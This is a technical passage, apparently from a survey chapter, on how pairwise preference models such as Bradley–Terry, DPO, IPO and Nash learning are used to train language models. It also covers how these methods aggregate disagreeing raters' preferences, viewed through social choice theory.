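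This is the problem of unconnected groups from the section on estimation, with each prompt as its own group. The network gives every reply a number, and similar prompts probably get similar constants because the network uses the same parameters for every prompt, but no comparison tests this. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all rewards so that replies written by their raters averaged zero, which fixes only one constant for the whole data set. A reply with a reward of 3 is not necessarily better than a reply to another prompt with a reward of 1. A rule such as "show the reply only if its reward exceeds 2" therefore needs separate evidence.

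Comparing replies to different prompts would link the groups. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, found that such comparisons produced better reward models, especially when the replies to each prompt were similar in quality. But they simulated the raters with an existing reward model, which already placed every reply on one scale. A person may have no stable opinion on whether a good poem is better than a good bug fix.

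The comparisons also don't show why a rater preferred a reply. If the better replies in a data set are usually longer, a reward model that favours length may fit the data as well as one that favours accuracy. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, point out that the standard model treats all differences between two options as equally plausible reasons for a choice. They kept the Bradley–Terry formula but steered the model towards ten features with plain-language names, such as privacy or emotional depth. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, this improved predictions of choices that the model had not seen.

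### What a difference in reward measures

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the win rates unchanged, but the formula fixes the rewards' scale, because a gap of 1 always means a win rate of 73%. Sun and colleagues point out that this assumes a random utility model in which the noise is each rater's bias towards a reply, and the difference between a rater's biases towards any two replies has a standard logistic distribution.

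Reward is therefore measured in units of the raters' noise. If two replies differ by 2 units of quality and the noise has a scale of 2, the fitted gap is 1. If more careful raters halve the noise, the fitted gap becomes 2, although the replies are the same. The gap also depends on how easily raters notice a difference. Nearly every rater might notice a reply that breaks off in mid-sentence, while few would notice a wrong drug dose in an otherwise polished one. The reward model would then penalise the broken sentence more heavily than the wrong dose.

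This matters when the size of a reward is weighed against something else, as in the next step of training, but not when a developer only wants to know which reply raters would probably prefer.

### The best policy under a penalty

Once the reward model is ready, developers adjust the policy to produce replies with high rewards. They do not simply maximise the reward, because the reward model is accurate only for replies similar to those it learned from, and because the policy might end up giving the same reply every time. Instead they subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage. For a single prompt, the objective is

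J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where π(y) is the policy's probability of reply y, π_ref(y) is the reference policy's probability, and both sums run over all possible replies. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty.

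The policy that maximises J has an exact formula. To find it, define a new distribution q by

q(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(q(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Putting that into J and collecting terms gives

J = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / q(y)).

The first term does not depend on π. The remaining sum is the KL divergence of π from q, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals q. The best policy is therefore q.

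This is Luce's choice rule. The menu is the set of all possible replies, and the strength of a reply is its reference probability times exp(reward/β). For example, suppose three replies have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, their strengths are 0.5, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48. Dividing each strength by their total, 2.79, gives the probabilities in the fourth row.

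| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Strength at β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.48 |
| Best policy at β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Best policy at β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Best policy at β = 5 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

At β = 1, keeping the reference policy would give an average reward of 0.70 with no penalty. Always giving reply 3 would raise the reward to 2, but the penalty of 1.61 would leave only 0.39. The best policy has an average reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, which leaves 1.03.

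The comparisons leave a constant undetermined in the rewards for each prompt, but this does not affect the best policy, because adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt multiplies every strength by the same factor. The scale of the rewards does matter, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. If developers replace their raters with more consistent ones and keep β the same, the fitted gaps between rewards grow and the policy moves further from the reference, even if the new raters have the same tastes.

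The reference probabilities also prevent the problem of the two buses. If reply 3 has two equivalent wordings, each with a reference probability of 0.1 and a reward of 2, each wording gets a strength of 0.74. Their total is still 1.48, so the other replies keep their shares. The two wordings split the probability that the reference policy had already given to their shared meaning, whereas the second recording in Debreu's example adds new strength to the menu.

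The best policy follows Luce's rule because of the choice of penalty, and this result requires no assumption about how raters choose. The policy would have the same form if the rewards came from a spelling checker. A trained network only approximates this policy, because the training algorithm uses a limited number of sampled replies.

### Direct preference optimization, step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits a reward model and then a policy. The second step takes a lot of compute and is often unstable, because the policy has to generate new replies throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) how to fit the policy directly to the comparisons. DPO rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the reward in terms of the policy.

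Start with the best policy π* for some reward and solve for that reward, now writing the prompt x explicitly:

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).

In the example above, the logarithm of the probability ratio is −1.03 for reply 1, −0.03 for reply 2 and 0.97 for reply 3. Adding ln Z = 1.03 recovers the rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible reply.

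The Bradley–Terry model removes this obstacle. It makes the probability that a rater prefers w to l depend only on r(x, w) − r(x, l). Both rewards contain the same term β ln Z(x), so it cancels:

P(w preferred) = σ( β ln(π*(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)) − β ln(π*(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)) ).

Every quantity on the right is now a probability that a language model can compute. Z would also cancel in Thurstone's model with noise of equal size, because that model too depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It would not cancel if the choice depended on the ratio of the rewards, or if the two replies answered different prompts with different values of Z. DPO in this form therefore cannot use the comparisons between prompts that Sun and colleagues recommend.

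The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy π that the developer is training, and maximises the likelihood of the raters' choices:

loss = −ln σ( β ln(π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)) − β ln(π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)) ).

This is the reward model's loss with β ln(π/π_ref) as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward and prove that it can represent any set of choice probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model allows. It also fixes the undetermined constant for each prompt at the value that makes Z(x) equal 1.

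Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and the predicted chance of each choice is 50%. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the other. The step size is proportional to one minus the probability that the policy currently assigns to the rater's choice, the same factor as in the Elo update. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate when they left this factor out. With it, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and conducting short dialogues, in models of up to six billion parameters.

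The success of DPO is not evidence that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and the two-step method have the same best policy even when the Bradley–Terry model is false, as long as some finite set of rewards fits the choices best. If the raters violate the product rule, both methods base their policy on the same ill-fitting scores.

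The proof also assumes that both methods reach their exact optimum, and in practice they train on different replies. DPO normally uses a fixed set of comparisons, whereas reinforcement learning generates new replies and scores them with the reward model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe a theorem by Song and colleagues on this difference. To guarantee the best policy, methods like DPO need data that cover the replies of every policy that training could produce, while for reinforcement learning it is enough that the data cover the best policy's replies.

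### Unanimous preferences

If every rater prefers reply 1 to reply 2, the fitted gap in reward grows without bound, as the rating gap does for an undefeated chess player. In chess this is mainly a nuisance, but here it changes the policy. The best policy depends on the reward divided by β, and an infinite gap stays infinite when divided by any β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the policy then never gives reply 2, however strong the penalty.

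The penalty weakens gradually as the raters approach unanimity. If two replies are equally probable under the reference policy, the best policy's odds are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 10, the policy chooses the preferred reply 53.5% of the time when 80% of raters prefer it, and 61.3% of the time when 99% do. The figure would still be 80% if only one rater in a million disagreed, and it reaches 100% only when the raters are unanimous.

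But unanimity is common in the data, even when it is rare among people. If 80% of raters prefer reply 1, three raters will all choose it about half the time. In typical data sets, only one rater judges each pair, so the observed preference is always 100%. Sun and colleagues note that such data often contain only one comparison for every two replies. Nearly all replies have therefore won or lost every comparison they were in, and fitting a separate score to each would give infinite values.

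A reward model avoids this because it has no separate score for each reply and has to give similar replies similar rewards. Developers often restrain it further by stopping training early or penalising large parameters. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the resulting underfitting keeps the two-step method close to its reference policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection, although developers can stop its training early too.

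### An alternative with bounded rewards

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds, which rise steeply as a win rate nears 100%. Raising a reply's win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds as much reward as raising it from 50% to 91%. In their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), the reward is the win rate itself, averaged over opposing replies. This average cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect. The best policy is again a Luce rule, in which a reply's strength is its reference probability times exp(average win rate/β).

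The table shows the percentage of the time that the best policy gives reply 1 when each reply makes up half of the reference policy's output and half of the opponents. The values of β are not comparable between the two methods because the rewards are on different scales.

| Raters who prefer reply 1 | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
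| 80 | 80 | 53.5 | 95.3 | 57.4 |
| 99 | 99 | 61.3 | 99.3 | 62.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.3 | 62.2 |

Like DPO, IPO needs no separate reward model. Its loss for one comparison is proportional to

( ln(π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)) − ln(π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)) − 1/(2β) )².

IPO uses the same difference between the two logarithms as DPO, but sets a target of 1/(2β) for it. If the difference grows past the target, IPO's loss rises, so training reduces the difference again. DPO's loss keeps falling as the difference grows, though by less and less.

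Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran a simulation with three options, using one comparison of each pair, and the outcomes formed a consistent order. DPO learned to always choose the option that won both its comparisons, at every penalty they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong. The results agree with the mathematics, but the simulation involved no language model, and because each option had its own parameter, nothing besides the penalty could prevent overfitting.

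IPO gains its robustness by giving up a useful property of the Bradley–Terry model. When that model is correct, the gap in score between two replies does not depend on which other replies the raters saw, whereas the gap in average win rate does. The chooser from earlier has strengths of 6, 3 and 1 for A, B and C. If the opponents are A and B in equal numbers, A's average win rate is 0.17 higher than B's. If the opponent is always C, the difference is only 0.11. The gap in score is 0.69 in both cases. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by separating the policy that supplies the opponents from the reference policy in IPO's formula.

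IPO also does not guarantee that the policy stays near the reference. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO's loss restricts only the ratio between the probabilities of the two replies in a comparison. Suppose the reference policy gives three replies probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and raters compare only the first two. A policy with probabilities of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.92 has the same ratio between those two replies, and therefore the same loss as the reference, but 92% of the time it gives the third reply, which nobody has judged. DPO's loss has the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge it in an appendix, and their proof that IPO has a single best policy assumes that the comparisons cover every reply the reference policy can give. Standard reinforcement learning is less prone to this problem because it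 calculates the penalty on replies that the policy itself produces.

### When only the order of replies matters

Some uses of a reward model require only the order of the replies. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N replies to a prompt and the software shows the one with the highest reward. Squaring positive rewards or taking their logarithms would not change the selection. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that the Bradley–Terry model is sufficient but not necessary. A reward model only has to put replies in the right order, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss also fits the probabilities, which may be harder.

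Their alternative labels every preferred reply 1 and every rejected reply 0, trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the prompt and that single reply, and uses the predicted log-odds of a 1 as the reward. The classifier estimates how often a reply beats a random opponent, but it ignores who the opponent was. Zermelo made the same objection to counting wins in an unfinished tournament. When the language model samples all the opponents at random, differences in their strength should average out over many comparisons.

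Sun and colleagues compared Bradley–Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models of two to eight billion parameters and two public sets of prompts. They simulated the raters with an existing reward model and added errors to its judgments. They then used each new reward model to pick the best of 500 replies and checked the choice against the original reward model. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as errors increased, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

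The chance of a correct label in the simulation was a sigmoid of the true gap in reward, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so a mismatch between the model and the raters cannot explain why the classifiers did better. They seem to have worked better with limited, noisy data. Human data probably fall in the range where the classifiers had the advantage, since the agreement rate that Ouyang and colleagues reported implies that an individual rater disagrees with the majority on 16% to 27% of pairs. But human errors may have patterns that random errors lack, such as a shared preference for long replies, and the experiment could not test how either method handles those.

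The argument about order does not extend to the penalised objective, where the distances between rewards also matter. If the rewards in the earlier example were 0, 1 and 10 instead of 0, 1 and 2, their order would be the same, but at β = 1 the best policy's probability of giving reply 3 would rise from 53% to more than 99.9%. A developer who trains a policy on a classifier's rewards can adjust β to correct the overall scale of the rewards, but not the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

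### Comparisons with other losses in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have used larger models and standard benchmarks. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a model that gives each reply a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The probability that one reply beats another is the probability that a rating drawn for the first exceeds a rating drawn for the second. Training maximizes the probability of the raters' choices, and each reply's reward is the mean of its rating distribution. This mean lies between 1 and 9, so a unanimous preference cannot produce an infinite gap between two replies' rewards. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the ratings are continuous and have Gumbel distributions of equal width.

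The researchers trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with each loss. It scored 1.1% to 2.1% lower on every benchmark with the Bradley–Terry loss. They also compared several losses on a smaller Qwen model, using 500 role-playing prompts with five to ten replies each. The table gives the average of four accuracy measures, in per cent. The loss in the second row requires the preferred reply to score higher by a margin. For the last row, the training data also include a label of good, normal or bad for each reply.

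| Loss | Trained on role-play data | Trained on role-play and general data |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Ratings from 1 to 9 | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Ratings with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

Adding a margin to the Bradley–Terry loss improved results nearly as much as the ratings did. The difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points is too small to be meaningful with 500 prompts. The quality labels helped more, at least with the mixed data, but they add information about the replies, so this gain does not show that the Bradley–Terry formula was the problem.

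A different kind of alternative, the generative reward model, writes a critique of a reply before rating it. The same paper reprints results from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained both kinds of reward model with 27 billion parameters. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Benchmark | Bradley–Terry | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Bench | 81.7 | 86.9 |
| PPE Preference | 68.3 | 64.7 |
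| PPE Correctness | 66.7 | 59.8 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 |

Each model scores higher than the other on two benchmarks, by up to 11 points. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also reports averages without Reward Bench, because some of that benchmark's questions are known to have leaked into training data. These averages are 64.3% for the Bradley–Terry model and 64.5% for the generative one. The choice of benchmark therefore matters far more than the choice between these two methods. All these tests measure how often a reward model picks the right reply, which depends mainly on the order of the rewards, so they give little evidence about whether the distances between rewards are right for training a policy.

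### How far current training relies on the model

The Bradley–Terry loss is still the usual starting point in published work. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it the canonical way to build a reward model, and Wojtowicz and colleagues (2026) describe the Bradley–Terry model as the standard preference model for training language models. Fang and colleagues list classifiers, other link functions and direct methods as alternatives. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends interpreting the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process.

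Raheja and Pochhi sort seven common training methods by the preference model behind them. They list the Bradley–Terry model for four (standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, DPO, SimPO and GRPO) and other models for IPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO, for example, needs only a label of good or bad for each reply, not a comparison between replies.

Two of the entries under Bradley–Terry need qualification. SimPO replaces DPO's implicit reward with the average log-probability per token, so it needs no reference policy, and it subtracts a fixed margin from the difference in reward between the two replies before applying the sigmoid. With a margin, the two replies' probabilities of winning no longer add up to one. Rao and Kupper use the same formula for comparisons that can end in a tie. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares the rewards of several replies to the same prompt.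 Those rewards can come from checking a mathematical answer or running a program's tests, in which case the Bradley–Terry model is not used.

Most of the methods above assume that each reply has a single score and change only how scores relate to raters' choices. Some alternatives drop that assumption because raters disagree or their preferences form cycles.

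## Disagreeing raters and cyclic preferences

A reward model gives each reply one number, even when the people who judged the replies disagree. If the raters want the same thing and disagree only because they make mistakes, the number estimates a quality they are all trying to judge. If they want different things, the number is more like an election result, and the fitting method determines how their votes count.

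Suppose five raters each compare every pair among three replies. Three of them rank the replies A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. The table shows win rates in per cent.

| | A beats B | A beats C | B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' choices | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Bradley–Terry fit | 42.4 | 77.6 | 82.4 |

A beats each rival by three votes to two. Yet the fitted scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so the model ranks B first and predicts that most raters prefer B to A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives the same example with colours instead of replies.

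### Average win rates and Borda count

The fit ranks B first because its ranking depends only on total wins, and B has seven, A has six and C has two. B's unanimous wins over C more than make up for its narrow loss to A. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry fit to pooled comparisons orders the options by their average win rate, whatever the reason for the disagreement. This average is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked lower on each ballot.

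At the best fit, each option's expected wins equal its observed wins. If i has a higher score than k, the model predicts that i beats k more than half the time and does better than k against every other opponent. So when raters compare every pair equally often, i has more expected wins than k, and therefore more observed wins.

The theorem assumes that pairs are sampled evenly, data are unlimited, and each option can have any score. It also adds a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single finite solution. Even sampling matters because the fit would put A first if the five raters compared B with C less than a third as often as each of the other pairs. In practice, a language model usually writes the replies that raters see, so the replies it writes most often have the most influence on the average.

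Dropping C from the comparison also puts A first, because A then has 60% of the votes against its only rival. The Bradley–Terry model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), so a fitted model predicts the same odds between A and B on every menu. But the fitted scores depend on which options the raters compared. If the raters' choices followed one set of strengths, removing C would change only the precision of the estimates.

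The ranking also violates Arrow's condition for voting rules. Suppose the two raters in the minority change their ranking from B, C, A to B, A, C. No rater's preference between A and B has changed, but the average win rates are now 80% for A and 70% for B, so A moves into first place.

B may still be a reasonable choice for the original five raters, because none of them ranks it last, while two rank A last. However, this argument depends on including C, a reply that every rater considers worse than B.

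### Strong preferences and hidden context

A win rate measures how many raters prefer a reply, but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students with low incomes. Suppose including this information lowers the value of a reply by one unit for 80% of users and raises it by 20 units for the other 20%. The information adds 3.2 units on average, but replies that include it lose 80% of their comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

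No method that uses only comparisons can solve this problem in general. If the minority gained 2 units instead of 20, the average value of the information would be −0.4, but no comparison would change. The fitted order matches the order of average values if the differences between raters act like independent noise with the same distribution for every reply. They do not in the Pell Grant example, because income has a much larger effect on how people value one reply than on how they value the other.

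Counting average wins also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the first example, two of the three raters who favour A could claim to prefer C to B. B would then have five wins and A would come first with six.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. They studied a public data set in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They tested the resulting reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both halves.

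Their remedy gives each reply a distribution of possible values instead of a single number. One version describes the distribution by a mean and a standard deviation, using the formula that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models' choices. Another assigns probabilities to a list of evenly spaced values. The developer can then judge a reply by a pessimistic estimate, such as the value it has only a 1% chance of falling below. With the second version, this reduced the rate of harmful choices to 13.4%, while accuracy at recognising helpful replies fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Ranking replies in the ordinary way with the same model gave a harmful-choice rate of 32.1%, so the improvement came from using the pessimistic estimate. The method assumes that the values of two replies vary independently, although the same rater judges both.

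### Menus of more than two replies

Some developers ask raters to pick the best of several replies, and Luce's rule extends the standard loss to this case. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that training this way can reverse what a reward model learns, because almost any reply has many equivalent wordings. In their version of the two-buses example, people choose their favourite pet from a list of "dog", "cat" and "feline".

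Suppose 60% of raters like one kind of reply, 40% like another, and nobody cares about differences within a kind. If raters choose among two replies of the popular kind and one of the other, the popular replies get 30% of the choices each and the other gets 40%. Fitting Luce's rule to these choices gives the less popular kind a reward that is higher by ln(4/3), or 0.29. With one reply of each kind, the popular kind's reward would be higher by ln(3/2), or 0.41.

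Xu and colleagues simulated this with a base model that wrote the popular kind of reply 80% of the time. When the raters saw two replies at a time, both standard reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization (DPO) learned to write the popular kind almost always. When the raters saw more than two, both methods learned to write the unpopular kind almost always.

The researchers also prove that training fails if the popular kind's support among raters is smaller than the average share of places it takes up on menus that contain both kinds. In the simulation, the support is 60%, and the share is 50% on menus of two, 60% on menus of three and 66% on menus of four. So a base model that already writes mostly popular replies makes the failure more likely.

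They found the same reversal with a neural reward model trained on answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions that made it choose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases when each training menu had one answer from each model. It did worse than chance when each training menu had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. The experiment does not show how often the problem occurs in practice, because it used simulated raters and a deliberately unbalanced menu, and the published results come from a single question.

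Recording that the chosen reply beat each of the others does not solve the problem, although Xu and colleagues suggest splitting choices into pairs as a possibly more robust heuristic. In the Oppenheimer experiment, a rater who chose the GPT-3.5 answer would add three wins over GPT-4, while a rater who chose a GPT-4 answer would add only one win over GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 would then win 56% of the comparisons between the two models with only 30% support. Splitting full rankings into pairs avoids this problem, because each rater contributes three comparisons between the models whichever one they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT.

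The paper concedes that the flaw is "not pronounced" in the usual method, in which raters compare two replies and the developer fits a reward model before training the policy. The more popular kind of reply wins 60% of these comparisons, no matter how many wordings each kind has. The flaw is no more pronounced in DPO when it is trained on pairs of replies.

Some other methods fail even with pairwise comparisons. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the variety of people's preferences, uses the policy's probability for each reply as that reply's strength. Suppose there are two kinds of reply, and 60% of raters prefer the first kind. Each reply of that kind should then be 1.5 times as probable as each reply of the second. If there are ten possible replies of the first kind and a hundred of the second, the policy gives the first kind only 15/115, or 13%, of the time. Xu and colleagues expect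 this to favour long replies, because a long reply has more equivalent wordings.

### Tests from social choice theory

Social choice theorists, who study how groups can combine their members' preferences, judge voting rules by whether they satisfy conditions called axioms. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) applied this approach to models fitted to pooled comparisons, with practical uses in mind. For example, other researchers had asked online workers which of two patients should receive a kidney, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the answers to help set priorities for a kidney exchange.

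Their results cover the Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's model with normal noise, among others, as long as each option has its own score.

| Condition | Requirement | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | If A beats B more often than it loses to B, and does better than B against every other option, A ranks at least as high as B | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Another win for A over B never lowers A, or raises B, relative to any other option | Yes |
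| Pairwise majority consistency | If the majority choices form a ranking, the fit gives that ranking | No |
| Separability | If A ranks above B in two data sets, it does so when they are combined | No |

Majority consistency fails for the five raters. Their majority choices give the ranking A, B, C, but the fit gives B, A, C. Noothigattu and colleagues describe such cases as a trade-off rather than a pathology. In their account, the model preserves a strong preference, here the unanimous one for B over C, but overrides a narrow majority elsewhere.

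Separability can fail when the raters compare some pairs more often than others. Suppose A and B are each compared only with C. In the first data set, A wins 9 of 10 comparisons and B wins 80 of 100. In the second, A wins 30 of 100 and B wins 2 of 10. A has the higher score in each data set, but B has the higher score in the combined data, where A wins 39 of 110 and B wins 82 of 110. This can't happen in the Bradley–Terry model if both data sets compare every pair equally often, because the model then ranks options by their total wins, and the totals from the two data sets add up.

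A reward model for text cannot have a separate score for every possible reply. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study models whose reward is a weighted sum of a reply's features. With this restriction, a model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss can violate even Pareto efficiency, giving one reply a higher reward than another that every rater prefers. Most other convex losses have the same flaw, and it can appear even if the raters compare every pair equally often.

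Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the cause with a single rater. Suppose the rater values each reply at half its first feature plus its second. Reply A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 0) and C has (−0.1, 0.1), so the rater prefers A to C and C to B. If the weight vector's length is at most 1, weights of about (1.00, 0.06) minimize the Bradley–Terry loss. These give C a reward of −0.09 and B a reward of 0, which is the wrong order. This happens because the loss depends mainly on the comparisons with A, whose features differ most from the others'. Without the limit, larger weights could get all three comparisons right. With several raters, disagreement has a similar effect to the limit, because a large difference in reward makes the loss high for any rater who disagrees with it.

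Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem remains for more flexible reward functions, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks of fixed width with bounded parameters. For linear rewards, they restore Pareto efficiency under the idealised condition that the differences between compared replies have equal length and point evenly in all directions, but majority consistency can still fail. They suggest that these results matter most when a developer combines a few written principles, such as helpfulness and low toxicity, and treats each as a voter, since a large group of human raters is rarely unanimous.

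These proofs use carefully placed replies, so they do not show how common the violations are. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measured their frequency in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, using data from groups of five people who each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic of debate. A linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences.

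Nasipuri and colleagues propose a method that penalises each reversed preference directly. When majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops some of them to break it, but never a unanimous one. It reversed 0.4% of the unanimous preferences and 1.7% of the others. These figures cover only the preferences used for fitting, so they do not measure how well the method would work on new statements.

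Ge and colleagues had already proposed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top, considering first the replies that beat the most rivals by a majority, and places a reply only if some linear reward can rank it in that position without reversing a unanimous preference. The rule assumes that a linear reward can represent each rater's ranking. It is also slow with many replies, because each attempt to place a reply requires solving a separate optimisation problem.

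### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

When majority preferences form a cycle, no ranking can match all of them. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. The average win rates are 45% for A, 50% for B and 55% for C, so a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks C first. A policy that maximised this reward would always choose C, although 60% of raters prefer B to C.

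A maximal lottery chooses at random instead. Let m(x, y) be the share of raters who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

Σ p(x) q(y) m(x, y) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs of options. This means that no other way of choosing would beat p on average. In the example, the maximal lottery gives A 25%, B 50% and C 25%. Each option, played against this lottery, then wins exactly half the time. If one option beats every rival by a majority, it gets all the probability. The five raters from the first example therefore get A, whether or not C is available.

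Nash learning from human feedback searches for such a lottery over a language model's replies. Raheja and Pochhi describe it as a game between two policies, won by the one whose reply raters prefer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the method approximates maximal lotteries, and they cite a theorem that maximal lotteries are the only random voting rule to satisfy probabilistic versions of Arrow's main conditions. In their controlled experiments, the method followed majority preferences and handled cycles better than standard training.

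The method has two drawbacks. A reply that 51% of raters prefer to every alternative gets all the probability, even if the other 49% strongly dislike it. Average win rates would at least reflect that a rival was almost everyone's second choice. Training is also harder, because two policies that keep adapting to each other can cycle instead of converging. Raheja and Pochhi mention an algorithm, EGPO, whose policy converges to the equilibrium.

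Nash learning also needs a model of preferences that can represent cycles. The most general kind is a network that reads both replies and predicts which one raters would choose. A simpler kind keeps the score s and gives each reply two more numbers, x and y:

log-odds of i over j = s(i) − s(j) + x(i)y(j) − y(i)x(j).

If three replies have the same score and their points (x, y) are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, each reply beats the next one around the circle 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which x and y are zero for every reply.

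Such models are slower to use because they do not reduce a reply to one number. Picking the best of 16 replies takes 16 evaluations with an ordinary reward model, but 120 with a network that reads two replies at once and compares every pair. That network can also have a position bias, so the developer may have to run every comparison in both orders. An ordinary reward model has no position bias, because swapping the replies only changes the sign of the log-odds.

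### Separate scales for different raters

Another option is to give each type of rater its own scale. Raheja and Pochhi mention a version of DPO based on expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating each rater's type and refitting each type's preferences. The mathematics resembles that of the mixture of orderings Chawla and colleagues fitted to the answers of individual language models, but here the types are groups of people.

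Pooled pairwise comparisons cannot reveal these types. In one population, half the raters might rank three replies A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In another, all six rankings might be equally common. Both populations split evenly on every pair. But when raters choose from all three replies, nobody in the first population picks B, while a third of the second does. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof by Qin and colleagues that rankings of at least three replies are necessary to identify the types. In this example, however, pairs would be enough if the data recorded who made each choice, because everyone in the first population who prefers A to B also prefers B to C.

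*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) adapts a Bradley–Terry model to an individual from a few of that person's choices. The model made more errors when the raters in its training data agreed more often. If raters never disagree in the data, there is no evidence of how their preferences differ, and the expected error rate on questions that would divide them is 50%.

A developer with separate scales still has to decide which reply to give an unknown user. The developer can first ask the user to make a few choices, or combine the scales with a voting rule. Leaderboard operators face a similar decision when voters want different things from a language model.

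### Correlated reward models

A developer can also model how tastes for different replies are correlated, rather than sorting raters into types. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) uses the random utility model described in the discussion of the two buses, which has correlated normal noise. With this model, a person's choices between some options help predict their choices between others.

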